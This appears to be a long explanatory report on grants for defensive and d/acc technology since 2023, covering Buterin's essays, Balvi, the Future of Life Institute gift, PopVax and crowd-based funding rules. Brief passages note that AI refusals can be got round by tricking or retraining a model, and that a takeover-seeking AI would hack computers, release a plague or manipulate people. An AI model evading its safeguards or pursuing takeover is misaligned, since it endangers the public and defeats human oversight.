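# Grants for defensive AI and d/acc technologies since 2023: who paid, how much, and what was deployed

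## What counts as defensive technology, and how a grant becomes a working defence

Defensive technology protects people, computers or institutions against attack, disease or accident while adding little to anyone's power to do harm. Examples include vaccines, air filters and the encryption that keeps medical records private. Since 2023, foundations, governments, AI companies and holders of cryptocurrency fortunes have funded such technology because they worry that advanced AI may make cyberattacks and engineered pandemics much cheaper to carry out, and that protections may come too late.

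Some funders follow an approach called d/acc, short for decentralized, democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, named it in a November 2023 essay and refined it in January 2025. Other funders pay for similar work without using the label.

### Buterin's programme

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) appeared a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress, while a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was pressing a similar case. Buterin agrees with much of that case but disagrees about the direction progress should take. He argues that the profit motive alone will not produce enough of the technology that protects people from other technology, so somebody has to choose it deliberately. His model is solar panels, which improved so much because decades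 of concern about the climate moved governments and companies to fund the research.

The choice of technology depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how cheap and easy it is to attack compared with defending. Easy defence saves lives directly. Buterin also argues that free and loosely governed societies survive better where defence is easy, citing mountainous Switzerland as an example and the open Eurasian steppe as the opposite case. The historical evidence is thin, since he gives few examples and picked them because they fit. The practical argument is stronger. A country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to go after people who spread a disease, and one with secure computers has less reason to violate everyone's privacy to catch each hacker.

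Buterin's 2023 essay sorts defences into four fields, two for the physical world and two for the digital. Physical defence covers large-scale threats, and here Buterin rates resilient infrastructure above anti-missile systems, reasoning that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Biological defence works at the small scale and includes ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne germs, better ventilation, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines whose recipes anyone may use. The essay divides the digital world by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They can when a thief empties someone's online wallet, and cyber defence covers such cases with tools like hardened operating systems and security chips in phones. Information defence covers cases where people often cannot agree, such as misleading posts. Its main example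 is Community Notes, the feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter) that shows a correction only when users from different political camps approve of it. Buterin concedes that some information defence tools, the ones that help well-meaning people reach agreement, fit the word "defence" only loosely.

Protection is half of the d/acc programme. The follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), argues just as firmly that a defence should work without giving more power to a central authority, because central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. One example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Universal surveillance might stop many attacks but would fail this test, as would the milder practice of keeping biotechnology closed to public scrutiny. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall,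 therefore requires the projects it supports to be open source. Read strictly, d/acc excludes much defensive spending, such as a government contract for secret security software that may provide excellent protection without decentralizing anything.

### The older idea behind it

The principle of speeding up protection first predates Buterin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in 2002, in *Existential Risks*, under the name "differential technological development". He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology that can make a lot of money, and for some technologies a single breach would be enough for catastrophe. Governments and funders can still influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order, so he thought they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the ones that reduce the danger. In biology, that meant having vaccines,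 antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors in place before the means of making biological weapons spread.

The two programmes share this principle but disagree about which technologies to favour. Bostrom recommended surveillance for its broad protective value, and also superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because it could help to manage other risks. Buterin's ban on centralizing power rules out surveillance, and superintelligence is what d/acc supporters fear most. Even so, Buterin describes d/acc to effective altruists as a "re-branding" of the older idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values. Bostrom wanted to slow some technologies and speed up others, while Buterin's 2023 essay deals much more with speeding up than with slowing down.

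In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the principle into something a research funder could apply. They distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies, and argue that a funder must be able to foresee a technology's effects and speed up or delay its arrival. They conclude, modestly and probably rightly, that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), presents the same substance under a different name.

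In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, one of the group, gives examples of three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technology changes the dangerous thing, as carbon capture changes a coal plant. Defensive technology leaves it largely unchanged and shields people from it, as a seat belt does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. Sandberg expects the approach to work best where the protection acts directly on the problem, builds on existing tools and spreads easily. Philanthropy has an advantage here, because one willing funder is enough to start a protective invention even when all the others have wrongly turned it down, just as one reckless laboratory may be enough to release a dangerous one. But Sandberg warns that grants cannot produce everything, and that the approach suits general-purpose technologies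 poorly because nobody can predict their effects.

### Borderline cases

AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of the hard cases involve it. The largest is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Sandberg treats it as a very clear application of the principle, since disaster would probably follow if powerful AI arrived before a way to make it safe. In the three-way division, though, alignment is a safety technology, because it changes the AI model rather than protecting the world around it. None of Buterin's four fields includes it either. Some funders count alignment as defence and others do not, and both can cite a respectable text. Any total for "defensive AI" therefore depends on what was counted, which is rarely stated alongside the headline figure.

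*Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay written in response to d/acc, argues that defensive tools preserve the existing state of affairs, which is good only if that state of affairs deserves preserving. One of its examples is robustness research, which makes AI models harder to trick into ignoring their rules. This research looks safer to classify as defensive, but a dictator who uses AI models to watch the population would also want models that dissidents cannot subvert. Similarly, better bunkers may make a government readier to start a war.

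AI tools that search software for flaws are borderline because the same list of flaws helps both the person who repairs them and the person who breaks in, so a great deal depends on who gets it first. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, doubts that any simple test will sort such cases. Nuclear states have described their weapons as defensive, and a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that does not make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin answers that unclear boundaries do not refute a principle. That seems fair for air filters and masks, whose classification few people would dispute, but much of the AI that funders want to buy is borderline.

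### Why the market supplies too little

A public good is something many people benefit from whether or not they pay. In a hypothetical but typical case, one volunteer maintains a small open-source library that unpacks compressed files, and browsers, phones and hospital systems all contain it. Suppose a thorough security overhaul would cost $200,000 and spare each of 1,000 companies an expected loss of $2,000. The overhaul is worth $2 million in total, ten times its cost. No single company will pay for it, because it would spend $200,000 to save $2,000 and would get the repair free if someone else paid.

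Much defensive work creates more value than its makers can capture. Bostrom describes reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, as a global public good. Nielsen says the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and complains that Buterin's first essay never explains how to change the market so that safety is profitable. Buterin partly answers this in his second essay. He argues that a project that refuses to become a central point of control also gives up many of the usual ways of charging customers, so important open projects will sometimes need continuing support from outside the market.

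The argument does not cover everything labelled "security". Companies sell firewalls and fraud detection at a profit, and a grant for a product that customers would have bought anyway has little additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the money.

### The objection from short timelines

In his second essay, Buterin says the most compelling criticism of the first came from people who work on AI safety. They said that building vaccines and secure software is a fine plan for the next half-century, but that AI as capable as people might be three years away and superintelligence another three. On that schedule, they argued, developing defensive technology faster is not enough, and governments must also slow down harmful technology with rules strong enough to anger powerful people.

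Buterin's reply concedes a lot. He would begin with legal liability for the harm that AI causes, placed as close to the user as possible, though companies that build or offer the models could bear some of it. He also suggests a less familiar measure, making the owners of equipment liable when an AI system hijacks it to do catastrophic harm. Hospitals, laboratories and data centres would then have a financial reason to install defences, which a research grant cannot give them.

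If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would carry a chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own military.

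Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. The measures would give people time to build defences. An AI system trying to take over would have to hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and d/acc includes work on defending against each. This position is coherent, but it makes the defences depend on laws that no grant-maker can pass. It also means that a grant's value depends partly on how soon it produces a working defence. Nearly two of the first three years on the critics' schedule have passed since the reply appeared, and a tool that reached its users in 2032 would be too late on that schedule, however well it worked.

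Nielsen raises a different problem, which more time would not solve. Some inventions may be so destructive and so easy to make that the only protection is not knowing how to make them, so developing defences faster would not help.

### The forms money takes

Funders pay for defensive work in six main ways, and they ask for different things in return.

| Form | What the funder does | What the recipient owes |
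|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays for a proposed piece of work | A serious attempt and reports on it |
| Research contract | Pays for work to a specification | The agreed results |
| Gift | Hands over money with few conditions | Little or nothing |
| Usage credits | Gives free or cheaper access to its AI models | Use within the company's terms |
| Matching pool | Adds to other people's donations by a formula | Whatever the funding round requires |
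| Retroactive payment | Pays for work that has already proved useful | Nothing more |

Credits are the easiest of these to misread because companies usually value them at list price, which can be well above what it costs to run the models, and a recipient may never use them all. Matching pools often use quadratic funding, which gives many small donors more weight than one large donor. Buterin helped develop quadratic funding and, more recently, deep funding, which divides money among the software components that a project depends on.

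### From promise to reduced harm

Grant money can be committed, awarded or disbursed. The work it pays for can be built, adopted and, in the best case, shown to reduce harm. A hypothetical grant for the invented file-unpacking library can illustrate all six stages.

When a foundation announces, for example, $10 million to protect open-source software from AI-assisted attacks, the money is committed, meaning publicly promised, and newspapers report the figure. Nobody has received any of it yet, and the foundation may not pay if the donor's fortune shrinks or the board changes its mind.

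Nine months later, the foundation awards $600,000 to a team of three. They will rewrite the part of the library that reads files from strangers, and use formal verification. This means producing a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. An award names a recipient and an amount, but it can still fall through because of tax status or the terms of the agreement.

The foundation then pays out $200,000, its first payment, and holds back the rest until the team reaches agreed milestones. If the lead engineer leaves for a job at an AI company, the foundation may never pay the remaining $400,000. At this point, the programme's size could accurately be reported as $10 million, $600,000 or $200,000.

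Even if the engineer stays and the team finishes the new component, and it does what the proof covers, the component may be useless. The specification may have left out the case an attacker would exploit, or the new code may run so slowly that nobody wants it.

Adoption means regular use by people or systems outside the team, so it depends on people the grant didn't pay. The volunteer maintainer has to read thousands of lines of unfamiliar code and agree to look after them for years. Phone makers and hospitals then have to install the update. Sandberg gives the example of the coded locks that the United States began to put on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, a protective device that got much further on paper than in practice. The military resented the locks and delayed them for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

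With retroactive payment, the team builds the tool, and perhaps wins users for it, before any funder makes an award. The sixth stage, showing that the new component reduced harm, is no easier, because someone still has to compare the attacks that happened with those that would have happened without it. A year with few attacks proves little, since attackers may have moved to a neighbouring library or never have been interested in this one. Better evidence would be a class of flaw that disappears from the rewritten library but persists in similar ones, along with some reason to think nobody else was about to pay for the work.

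## Gifts from crypto fortunes: Balvi, Kanro and Buterin's later donations

Most of the traceable money behind Buterin's gifts to defensive technology came from Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency he never bought. SHIB was launched in August 2020 in the hope that it would become the next Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency created as a joke. Its founder, known by the alias Ryoshi, sent Buterin about half of all the tokens without asking him, which let the coin's promoters advertise the connection. Ryoshi reasoned that the coin would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell (Fortune, 2021).

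### From Shiba Inu to Balvi

By May 2021 speculation had made Buterin's holding enormous on paper, and he wanted to get out before the price collapsed. By his account, retold in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026), he phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to fetch a 78-digit number from his closet and add it to a second one, on a piece of paper in his backpack. Together the numbers presumably formed the key to his wallet. He sold what he could for ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, and gave about $50 million to GiveWell, which directs donations to charities it judges cost-effective. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion in Crypto Meme Coins*, an essay, also lists 1,050 ETH, then worth a little under $4 million, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

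Buterin gave some 50 trillion of his remaining SHIB tokens, with another 500 ETH, to CryptoRelief, a fund that Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain network Polygon, had started a month earlier when a second wave of Covid hit India. Press reports valued the SHIB at $1 billion. That value was doubtful because selling so many tokens would drive the price down, and SHIB fell 33 percent on news of the gift alone. Buterin now says CryptoRelief raised roughly $500 million from its share. In 2022, CoinGape put the sales at over $400 million. Both figures are far below $1 billion, but still much more than Buterin thought could be raised in such a thinly traded market.

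Reports differ on what happened to the rest. *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* (Haig) says that Buterin burned 90 percent of his SHIB (put it permanently out of use) and sent the other 10 percent to CryptoRelief. That leaves nothing for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit working on existential risks, but Buterin says it received as much as CryptoRelief did. If each received about 10 percent, he burned at most about 80 percent.

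In January 2022, CryptoRelief returned $100 million to Buterin because of problems with regulatory compliance and disbursement, according to BetaKit's *Vitalik Buterin fund gives financial booster shot to doctor's startup assessing airborne COVID-19 risk*. Buterin set up Balvi to give this money away. Another $100 million followed in June 2023, with $90 million from CryptoRelief and $10 million from Buterin himself, according to Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*.

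| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Shiba Inu's founder | Buterin | About half of all SHIB |
| May 2021 | Buterin | CryptoRelief | 50 trillion SHIB, sold for $400–500 million |
| May 2021 | Buterin | Future of Life Institute | A similar share, sold for about $500 million |
| January 2022 | CryptoRelief | Buterin, for Balvi | $100 million |
| June 2023 | CryptoRelief | Buterin, for further grants | $90 million |
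| June 2023 | Buterin | The same pool | $10 million |

Less money reached projects than moved between funds. In June 2023 CryptoRelief's website listed about $293 million in cryptocurrency and $20 million in the bank, according to the news site Unchained. Nailwal said at the time that more than $200 million remained for India, which fits if the $90 million had not yet left the wallet. Deducting those holdings and the $100 million already returned to Buterin from his original $500 million suggests that CryptoRelief spent a little under $90 million in India in its first two years. This estimate is rough because the fund also had other donors. Blockworks wrote that CryptoRelief had disbursed "hundreds of millions of dollars", which seems to be true only if the money returned to Buterin is included.

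CryptoRelief and Buterin promised all $200 million in response to Covid, before Buterin's first d/acc essay appeared, and the link to AI came later.

### How Balvi chooses

Balvi describes itself as a "scientific investment and direct gifting fund" for getting money quickly to valuable Covid projects. Buterin said in January 2022 that he would personally deploy the first $100 million, with help from science advisers, on work with higher risk and higher reward than CryptoRelief's. He did not name the advisers or say how they would compare proposals. The 2023 money sits in a multi-signature wallet, which releases a payment only when several keyholders approve it. This protects against theft and lost keys but does not replace independent scientific review.

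Buterin and Nailwal both insist on "maximal viable open-source" for whatever they fund. This is looser than the unconditional requirement in Buterin's later essay, because somebody has to decide what is viable. For example, a vaccine developer might publish its formula, keep its manufacturing methods private, and still argue that it had met the condition.

Balvi moved fast because it had so few people to consult. It announced its first recipients on 5 May 2022, about four months after the money came back from India. It also had the advantage Sandberg saw in philanthropy, a willingness to back applicants whom a conventional science funder might have turned away, including an organisation of Long Covid patients studying their own disease.

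The drawback is that one donor's scientific opinions can steer the whole portfolio. In June 2023 Buterin wrote that the research so far "strongly suggests" looking at viral persistence, the virus lingering in the body, as the deep cause of Long Covid. He may be right, but a public research agency would normally spread its money across several rival explanations and have a panel to challenge anyone who wanted to bet on one, and Balvi has no visible equivalent.

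### The grants

The first round of grants, made before 2023, came to more than $6.5 million (BlockTempo, 2022). RaDVaC, which develops open-source vaccines, received $2.5 million towards one that would be easy to use and would prevent infection as well as severe illness. Patient-led research on Long Covid received $3 million, including $2 million for biomedical studies. Developers of air purifiers also received grants. BetaKit (2022) also lists the University of New South Wales, for a tool to detect pandemics, and Raven, a doctor's startup that assesses the risk of catching Covid from the air in a room.

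In 2023 Balvi gave $15 million to the University of California San Diego for an institute on airborne disease. Clean air was by then a main theme of the programme. Buterin's plans for the second $100 million included better ventilation, disinfection with ultraviolet light, and HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles. He compared the aim to ending cholera with clean water. Clean air suits d/acc well because a filter works against many airborne germs, including unidentified ones, and its owner can run it without a central authority's permission. Several foundations now pay for similar work.

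*d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026), a survey for the crypto funding platform Gitcoin, lists two more Balvi grantees. Varro makes sensors for airborne pathogens, which complement filters because a building manager who knows that a virus is in the air can act before people fall ill. Openwater develops small ultrasound devices for medical imaging. Wider access to imaging may do a great deal for health, but it is only loosely connected with pandemic defence. The same is true of much of the Long Covid research, which aims to understand and treat harm that has already happened. Any total for "biosecurity" grants would depend on whether it included the imaging and Long Covid work.

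### PopVax and its unfinished trial

PopVax, an Indian company that uses AI to design vaccines, has the clearest recent milestone of the grantees. Its founder, Soham Sankaran, began with less than $50,000 and no background in biology. By March 2026, PopVax had manufactured a batch of its Covid vaccine, PVX-001, at its own plant in Hyderabad for human trials, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*. The vaccine is meant to protect against a broad range of variants, and its design is open source, so other manufacturers may study, copy and change it.

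Buterin responded to the news by writing that the d/acc roadmap was shipping, which was premature. Producing a clinical batch is an achievement for a team of this kind, but the batch is for testing, and nobody yet knows whether the vaccine protects people. In November 2024 PopVax announced that the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases would run the first trial in the United States, as part of a government programme for new Covid vaccines, but by March 2026 the company expected to start it in Australia within months. Neither PopVax nor the press appears to have reported a first injection by early December.

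Balvi's share of the credit is hard to separate from that of other funders. Sankaran also thanked the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and Ren Philanthropy. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has since bought equity in the company. Balvi's money could have made a large difference if it came early, when nobody else would pay, but almost none if it joined funders who would have covered the cost anyway. Live Bitcoin News does not give the dates or sizes of the payments, which are needed to judge this.

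Even if the trial succeeds, regulators would still have to approve the vaccine, and manufacturers would have to want to make it even though Covid vaccines already exist. The stronger case for the grant may be the production platform, which PopVax built from scratch and plans to use against hepatitis C, tuberculosis, Strep A and malaria. A team in Hyderabad that can quickly design and make a new vaccine would be valuable in a future pandemic even if PVX-001 fails.

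### The $400 million figure

Owocki says that Balvi and Kanro, a second fund of Buterin's, have distributed over $400 million. He gives no source or breakdown, and the figure is about twice what the public record supports, since the two transfers to Buterin and his own contribution total $200 million. The first round of grants and the San Diego gift total about $21.5 million, and Owocki gives no amounts for Varro or Openwater.

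Kanro could account for the difference, since Buterin has held a lot of cryptocurrency besides SHIB and may have passed some of it through that fund. Or the figure may have started as the "over $400 million" of SHIB that CryptoRelief reportedly sold, most of which never went to Balvi. Owocki's wording does not settle the question. He first writes that the two funds "distributed" the money, but later calls it Balvi's "allocation" without mentioning Kanro, and an allocation may be only a promise. Until someone publishes a breakdown, $200 million committed is the safer figure for Balvi, with an unknown part of it paid out.

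Buterin published the addresses of his wallets, so anyone can see each payment, often within minutes, and add up the total. The blockchain shows the amount and the address that received it, but not the recipient's name, what work the money was for, or whether the work succeeded. An American private foundation has to list its grants by name in its annual tax return, which comes out many months late but is still more useful for finding out what the money bought.

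Balvi most needs to publish a list of its grants with the result of each, including the failures. A fund that takes high risks should expect many failures, but without a count of them, outsiders can't tell its tolerance for risk from poor judgement. The public now hears about PopVax from Buterin, who funded it.

### Smaller personal gifts

Buterin also gives in his own name, usually in much smaller amounts. In late 2025 he sent 256 ETH, well under $1 million at the time, to two private messaging projects, Session and SimpleX Chat. Ordinary encryption hides a message's content but can still leave visible who is talking to whom, and how often. CryptoSlate's *Inside Vitalik's 256 ETH grants* describes how each project tries to hide that too. Session identifies users by a cryptographic key instead of a phone number and routes each message through several relays, none of which can see both the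 sender and the recipient. SimpleX has no permanent user identities. Two people connect through a one-time invitation, each relationship gets its own keys, and contact lists and message histories stay on the users' phones.

Both systems are open source and already work, so this money helps maintain them, which is less risky than funding a vaccine. It also pays for the kind of work Buterin thinks the market will not fund, since a messenger that collects almost nothing about its users has little to sell to advertisers.

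At the small end of the scale, the page *Vitalik Buterin* on the funding site Manifund lists $3,000 from him for a project to build anti-mosquito drones. He wrote in a comment that mosquitoes spread disease and also drive people indoors, where the air is less healthy. This grant has a clearer public explanation than several that were a thousand times larger.

### The Future of Life Institute

Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) half of the remaining SHIB because of its plan to address AI, biological and nuclear risks, work on peace, and help people establish what is true. He expected FLI to get $10–25 million for the tokens, but it raised roughly $500 million. FLI's website calls the gift "large and unconditional".

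The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began 2022 with net assets of $537.1 million, according to its accounts. That year it lost $150.8 million on its investments and granted $372.7 million to other charities. It had $11.6 million left at the end of 2022 and $1.2 million at the end of 2023.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave $372.7 million to charities in twelve months. It also says that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and its spending in 2025. FLI has only $1.2 million on its own books, so one or more of those charities probably holds the endowment. If so, much of the money recorded as grants was set aside for later use, and including it in a total for AI safety research would greatly overstate that total.

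FLI itself has spent far less. Its spending was $16.3 million in 2023, including $9.9 million in grants, and $17.4 million in 2024, according to tax data on ProPublica's page *Future Of Life Institute*. The figures for those two years don't support Malwa's statement that FLI is now "deploying hundreds of millions of dollars", though related organisations may have spent more and FLI may have increased its spending since.

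In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI in a post that Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes at length. He objected that FLI had turned from its original plan to political and cultural campaigning, and that large pools of money used this way can produce results that are "both authoritarian and fragile". His main example was biological safety, where he said FLI had concentrated on making AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. People can get around such refusals by tricking or retraining a model. Buterin argued that anyone who relies entirely on refusals will next want to ban open-source AI, because its users can remove them, and then to help one trusted company dominate the world. He added that governments tend to exempt their own security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, although those agencies are often a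 source of the danger.

Buterin says FLI answered that AI as capable as people is coming fast and that somebody has to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. This is close to the objection from short timelines, much of which he had conceded a year earlier. So he and FLI agree that defences may not arrive in time. They disagree about how much power governments and companies can safely be given in the meantime, though Buterin praised FLI's recent research on preventing AI from concentrating power and a "pro-human" declaration on AI that FLI supported.

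Buterin funded both Balvi and FLI with Shiba Inu tokens. He keeps control of Balvi, and outsiders learn little about its results, but he gave up all control over his gift to FLI and came to regret how FLI used it. If he had paid FLI in stages, with agreed aims, he could have withheld later payments. Instead, he raised his concerns with FLI several times and then posted them on X.

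## Funding decided by crowds, past results and dependency graphs

Balvi's grants depend heavily on Buterin's view of the science. He has also spent years developing rules that would take such decisions away from any single donor, mainly quadratic funding, retroactive funding and deep funding. Nearly all trials of these rules have taken place around Ethereum, so there is a record of how they perform for software but almost none for vaccines or air filters.

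### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed the rule in 2018. If people give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, its total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of those amounts:

Total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The donors have already paid part of this total. A matching pool, which usually comes from a foundation or a wealthy donor, covers the rest:

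Match = Total − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The organisers then multiply every match by the same factor, so that together the matches use up the pool.

In an invented example, a pool holds $10,000 and three projects each raise $100. A messaging app has 100 donors, the file-unpacking library has four, and a research tool has one.

| Project | Donations | Total by the formula | Match before scaling | Match paid |
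|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging app | 100 × $1 | (100 × 1)² = $10,000 | $9,900 | $9,706 |
| File-unpacking library | 4 × $25 | (4 × 5)² = $400 | $300 | $294 |
| Research tool | 1 × $100 | (1 × 10)² = $100 | $0 | $0 |

The squares and square roots correct the underfunding of public goods. An extra dollar attracts more matching money when many others have given, which compensates for the donor receiving only part of the benefit. Suppose each donor keeps giving until another dollar is no longer worth it to them. A donor who has given cᵢ then stops when their personal benefit from the last dollar the project receives equals √cᵢ divided by the sum of the square roots of all contributions. Those fractions add up to one, so the donors as a group get one dollar of benefit from the last dollar spent, and neither more nor less spending would leave them better off.

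The proof assumes that donors act independently, that they know what the project is worth to them, and that the matching pool is big enough to pay every match in full. Real pools have a fixed size, so matches are scaled to fit. The formula then divides up the pool, but the proof no longer guarantees that each project gets the right amount.

One person with 100 fake accounts can exploit the rule. If the research tool's only donor splits the $100 into $1 gifts from 100 accounts, the tool's match before scaling rises from $0 to $9,900. After scaling, the app and the tool receive $4,925 each, and the library's match falls to $149. If the donor also owns the tool, they also get the original $100 back.

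Organisers therefore check that donors are separate people. On the donation platform Giveth, most donors qualify through Passport, a service that scores evidence that an account belongs to a real and unique person. This makes cheating more expensive, but the attack in the example is still profitable if a convincing fake identity costs less than about $49. Giveth's *Matching Eligibility for Donations* also rules out matching for money that has already circulated through a project, so an owner can't collect more matching funds by donating the same dollars again.

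Identity checks don't detect collusion among real people, such as 100 donors who agree to support each other's projects. To limit such collusion, Giveth uses Connection-Oriented Cluster Matching, which reduces the match when a project's donors look closely connected. If it treated all 100 of the research tool's accounts as a single donor, the match would return to zero. The method may also reduce matches for projects supported by honest specialists in a small field, because they know each other and like the same projects.

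### The popularity problem

Buterin's main criticism of quadratic funding applies even when nobody cheats. He writes that it quickly becomes a popularity contest, in which teams spend a lot of effort campaigning and the money goes to products people can see. Software that works in the background may get nothing.

Gitcoin's record largely supports him. It has distributed over $60 million this way, by Owocki's count. In 2025 it invited data scientists to forecast the results of a $1.5 million round. According to Live Bitcoin News, eleven teams submitted valid models within 36 hours, before the round opened. The *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* lists useful predictors including the number of donors, the amount each had given in past rounds, and online attention. These mostly measure popularity, which may not match usefulness.

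Gitcoin's next round, GG24, included $200,000 for Ethereum developer tools. In October 2025, 1,028 people donated $29,739 to 55 projects, and their choices determined how the whole matching pool was divided. The project with the most donors was Passport, the identity service that donors had to use to have their gifts matched. In a smaller round for standards and data tools, funding was concentrated in analytics products, and Gitcoin reports the conclusion that quadratic funding alone is "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure.

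In a larger round in spring 2026, the organisers gave experts more influence. TheDAO Security Fund, named after an Ethereum investment fund that a hacker raided in 2016, contributed 500 ETH for projects that protect Ethereum and its users. Other donors raised the pool to 637 ETH, worth roughly $1.2–1.4 million based on the dollar value of their gifts. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) reports that 3,934 people donated about $315,000, and that donors with a security expert's badge counted four times as much as others. An AI agent had scored candidates for the badge against ten weighted criteria, according to EtherWorld's *An Introduction to Ethereum's DAO-Funded Security Model*.

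The largest match, 31.2 ETH, went to SEAL 911, which responds to emergencies such as hacks in progress. ZachXBT, who investigates crypto crime, received 25.4 ETH, and Revoke.cash, a tool for cancelling permissions that let other programs move money from a wallet, received 22.1 ETH. A cap of 5 percent per project limited the largest matches, and 134 projects shared the pool. Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security* confirms that the matching money has been paid out. EtherWorld, Giveth's media partner, praises the round but notes that Blockscout, a basic tool for inspecting blockchain records, did less well than the emergency responders and investigators. Giving experts extra weight doesn't seem to have removed the preference for visible work.

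### Retroactive funding

Retroactive programmes fund work that has already proved useful, because past usefulness is usually easier to judge than future usefulness. Optimism, a network that processes transactions cheaply on top of Ethereum, built the best-known one. It pays in its own token, OP, and has distributed over 60 million OP in seven rounds, by Owocki's count.

In the second round of Optimism's RetroPGF, 69 people holding voting badges divided 10 million OP among 195 projects and individuals, according to FAUN.dev's *RetroPGF Round 2 Results*. The recipients had contributed to Optimism's software through education, infrastructure or tools. If every ballot counted equally, each voter directed about 145,000 OP, nearly three times the average award of about 51,000 OP, so one voter's support could greatly increase a recipient's award.

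Buterin's criticism of retroactive funding follows from these numbers. He writes that a small expert electorate makes the vote less of a popularity contest but magnifies the effect of close personal ties with the voters. This can happen without corruption, because a voter faced with hundreds of projects will know some of the teams from conferences or shared work and will understand their achievements better than those of strangers.

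In Optimism's fourth round, in 2024, voters chose among 16 measures of impact and decided how much each should count, rather than judging projects one by one as they had before. The organisers then applied the resulting formula to all of the roughly 200 projects (Cervone 2024, *A deeper dive on the impact metrics for Optimism Retro Funding 4*). In a simplified case with two measures, a voter might give users 70 percent of the weight and fees 30 percent. A project with 10 percent of the users and 2 percent of the fees would then get 7.6 percent of the money on that ballot. Later, in the programme's seventh season, citizens voted on whole scoring algorithms (Cervone, *Retro Funding S7*).

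These changes make favouritism harder, because a voter can't easily raise a friend's share without also raising the share of every similar project. They also tie funding to things that are easy to count. One part of the seventh season, for example, rewarded applications for usage and growth in deposits. A valuable security tool could do badly under such a formula, because preventing a theft may leave no transaction to count.

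Optimism has stopped the programme for at least 12 months. In its *Guide to Season 9* (2026), the Optimism Foundation explains that letting the community allocate money no longer fits its business strategy, which has shifted towards large corporate customers. The foundation planned to propose other uses for some or all of the 775 million OP it had reserved for retroactive rewards, about twelve times what the seven rounds had paid. Retroactive funding can encourage new work only if people believe they will be paid for it later. Developers who spent 2025 building something in the hope of a reward had no contract entitling them to one.

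### Deep funding

Deep funding is Buterin's attempt to fund the background software that crowds overlook, without leaving the decision to a small group of insiders. It uses a dependency graph, which links each project to the software it relies on. For example, a digital wallet might depend on an encryption library, which in turn depends on a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Each link has a number for the share of the project's credit that should go to the software it relies on.

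People are bad at valuing things in isolation. Buterin cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and roughly the same to save 200,000. Jurors in deep funding therefore answer narrower questions, such as whether library A or library B contributed more to a project, and by how much. Each juror sees only a small random sample of the pairs. Anyone may enter an AI model that fills in the numbers for the whole dependency graph, and the jurors' answers determine which models to trust.

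In Buterin's design, the final numbers come from the mixture of models that best fits the jurors' answers. Suppose one model splits the money between A and B 80–20, another splits it 50–50, and a juror thinks A is worth twice as much as B. Giving the first model 56 percent of the weight and the second 44 percent produces a split of about 67–33, which matches the juror's answer. Hundreds of jurors will contradict one another, so a computer looks for the mixture with the smallest total error. That mixture also sets the shares for pairs that no juror examined.

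The contests have scored models in a similar way. An entrant explains in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that the 2026 scoring compares the logarithms of the ratios, so guessing twice the jurors' figure carries the same penalty as guessing half of it. The scoring also uses Huber loss, which limits the influence of a few extreme answers.

To find what a project deep in the graph receives, one multiplies the shares along the chain. The *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* update gives an example with $350,000 to distribute. If go-ethereum, a leading program for running Ethereum, has a 10 percent share, it earns $35,000. If its "originality" is 80 percent, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. Suppose one library deserves a fifth of that $7,000. It receives:

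$350,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = $1,400

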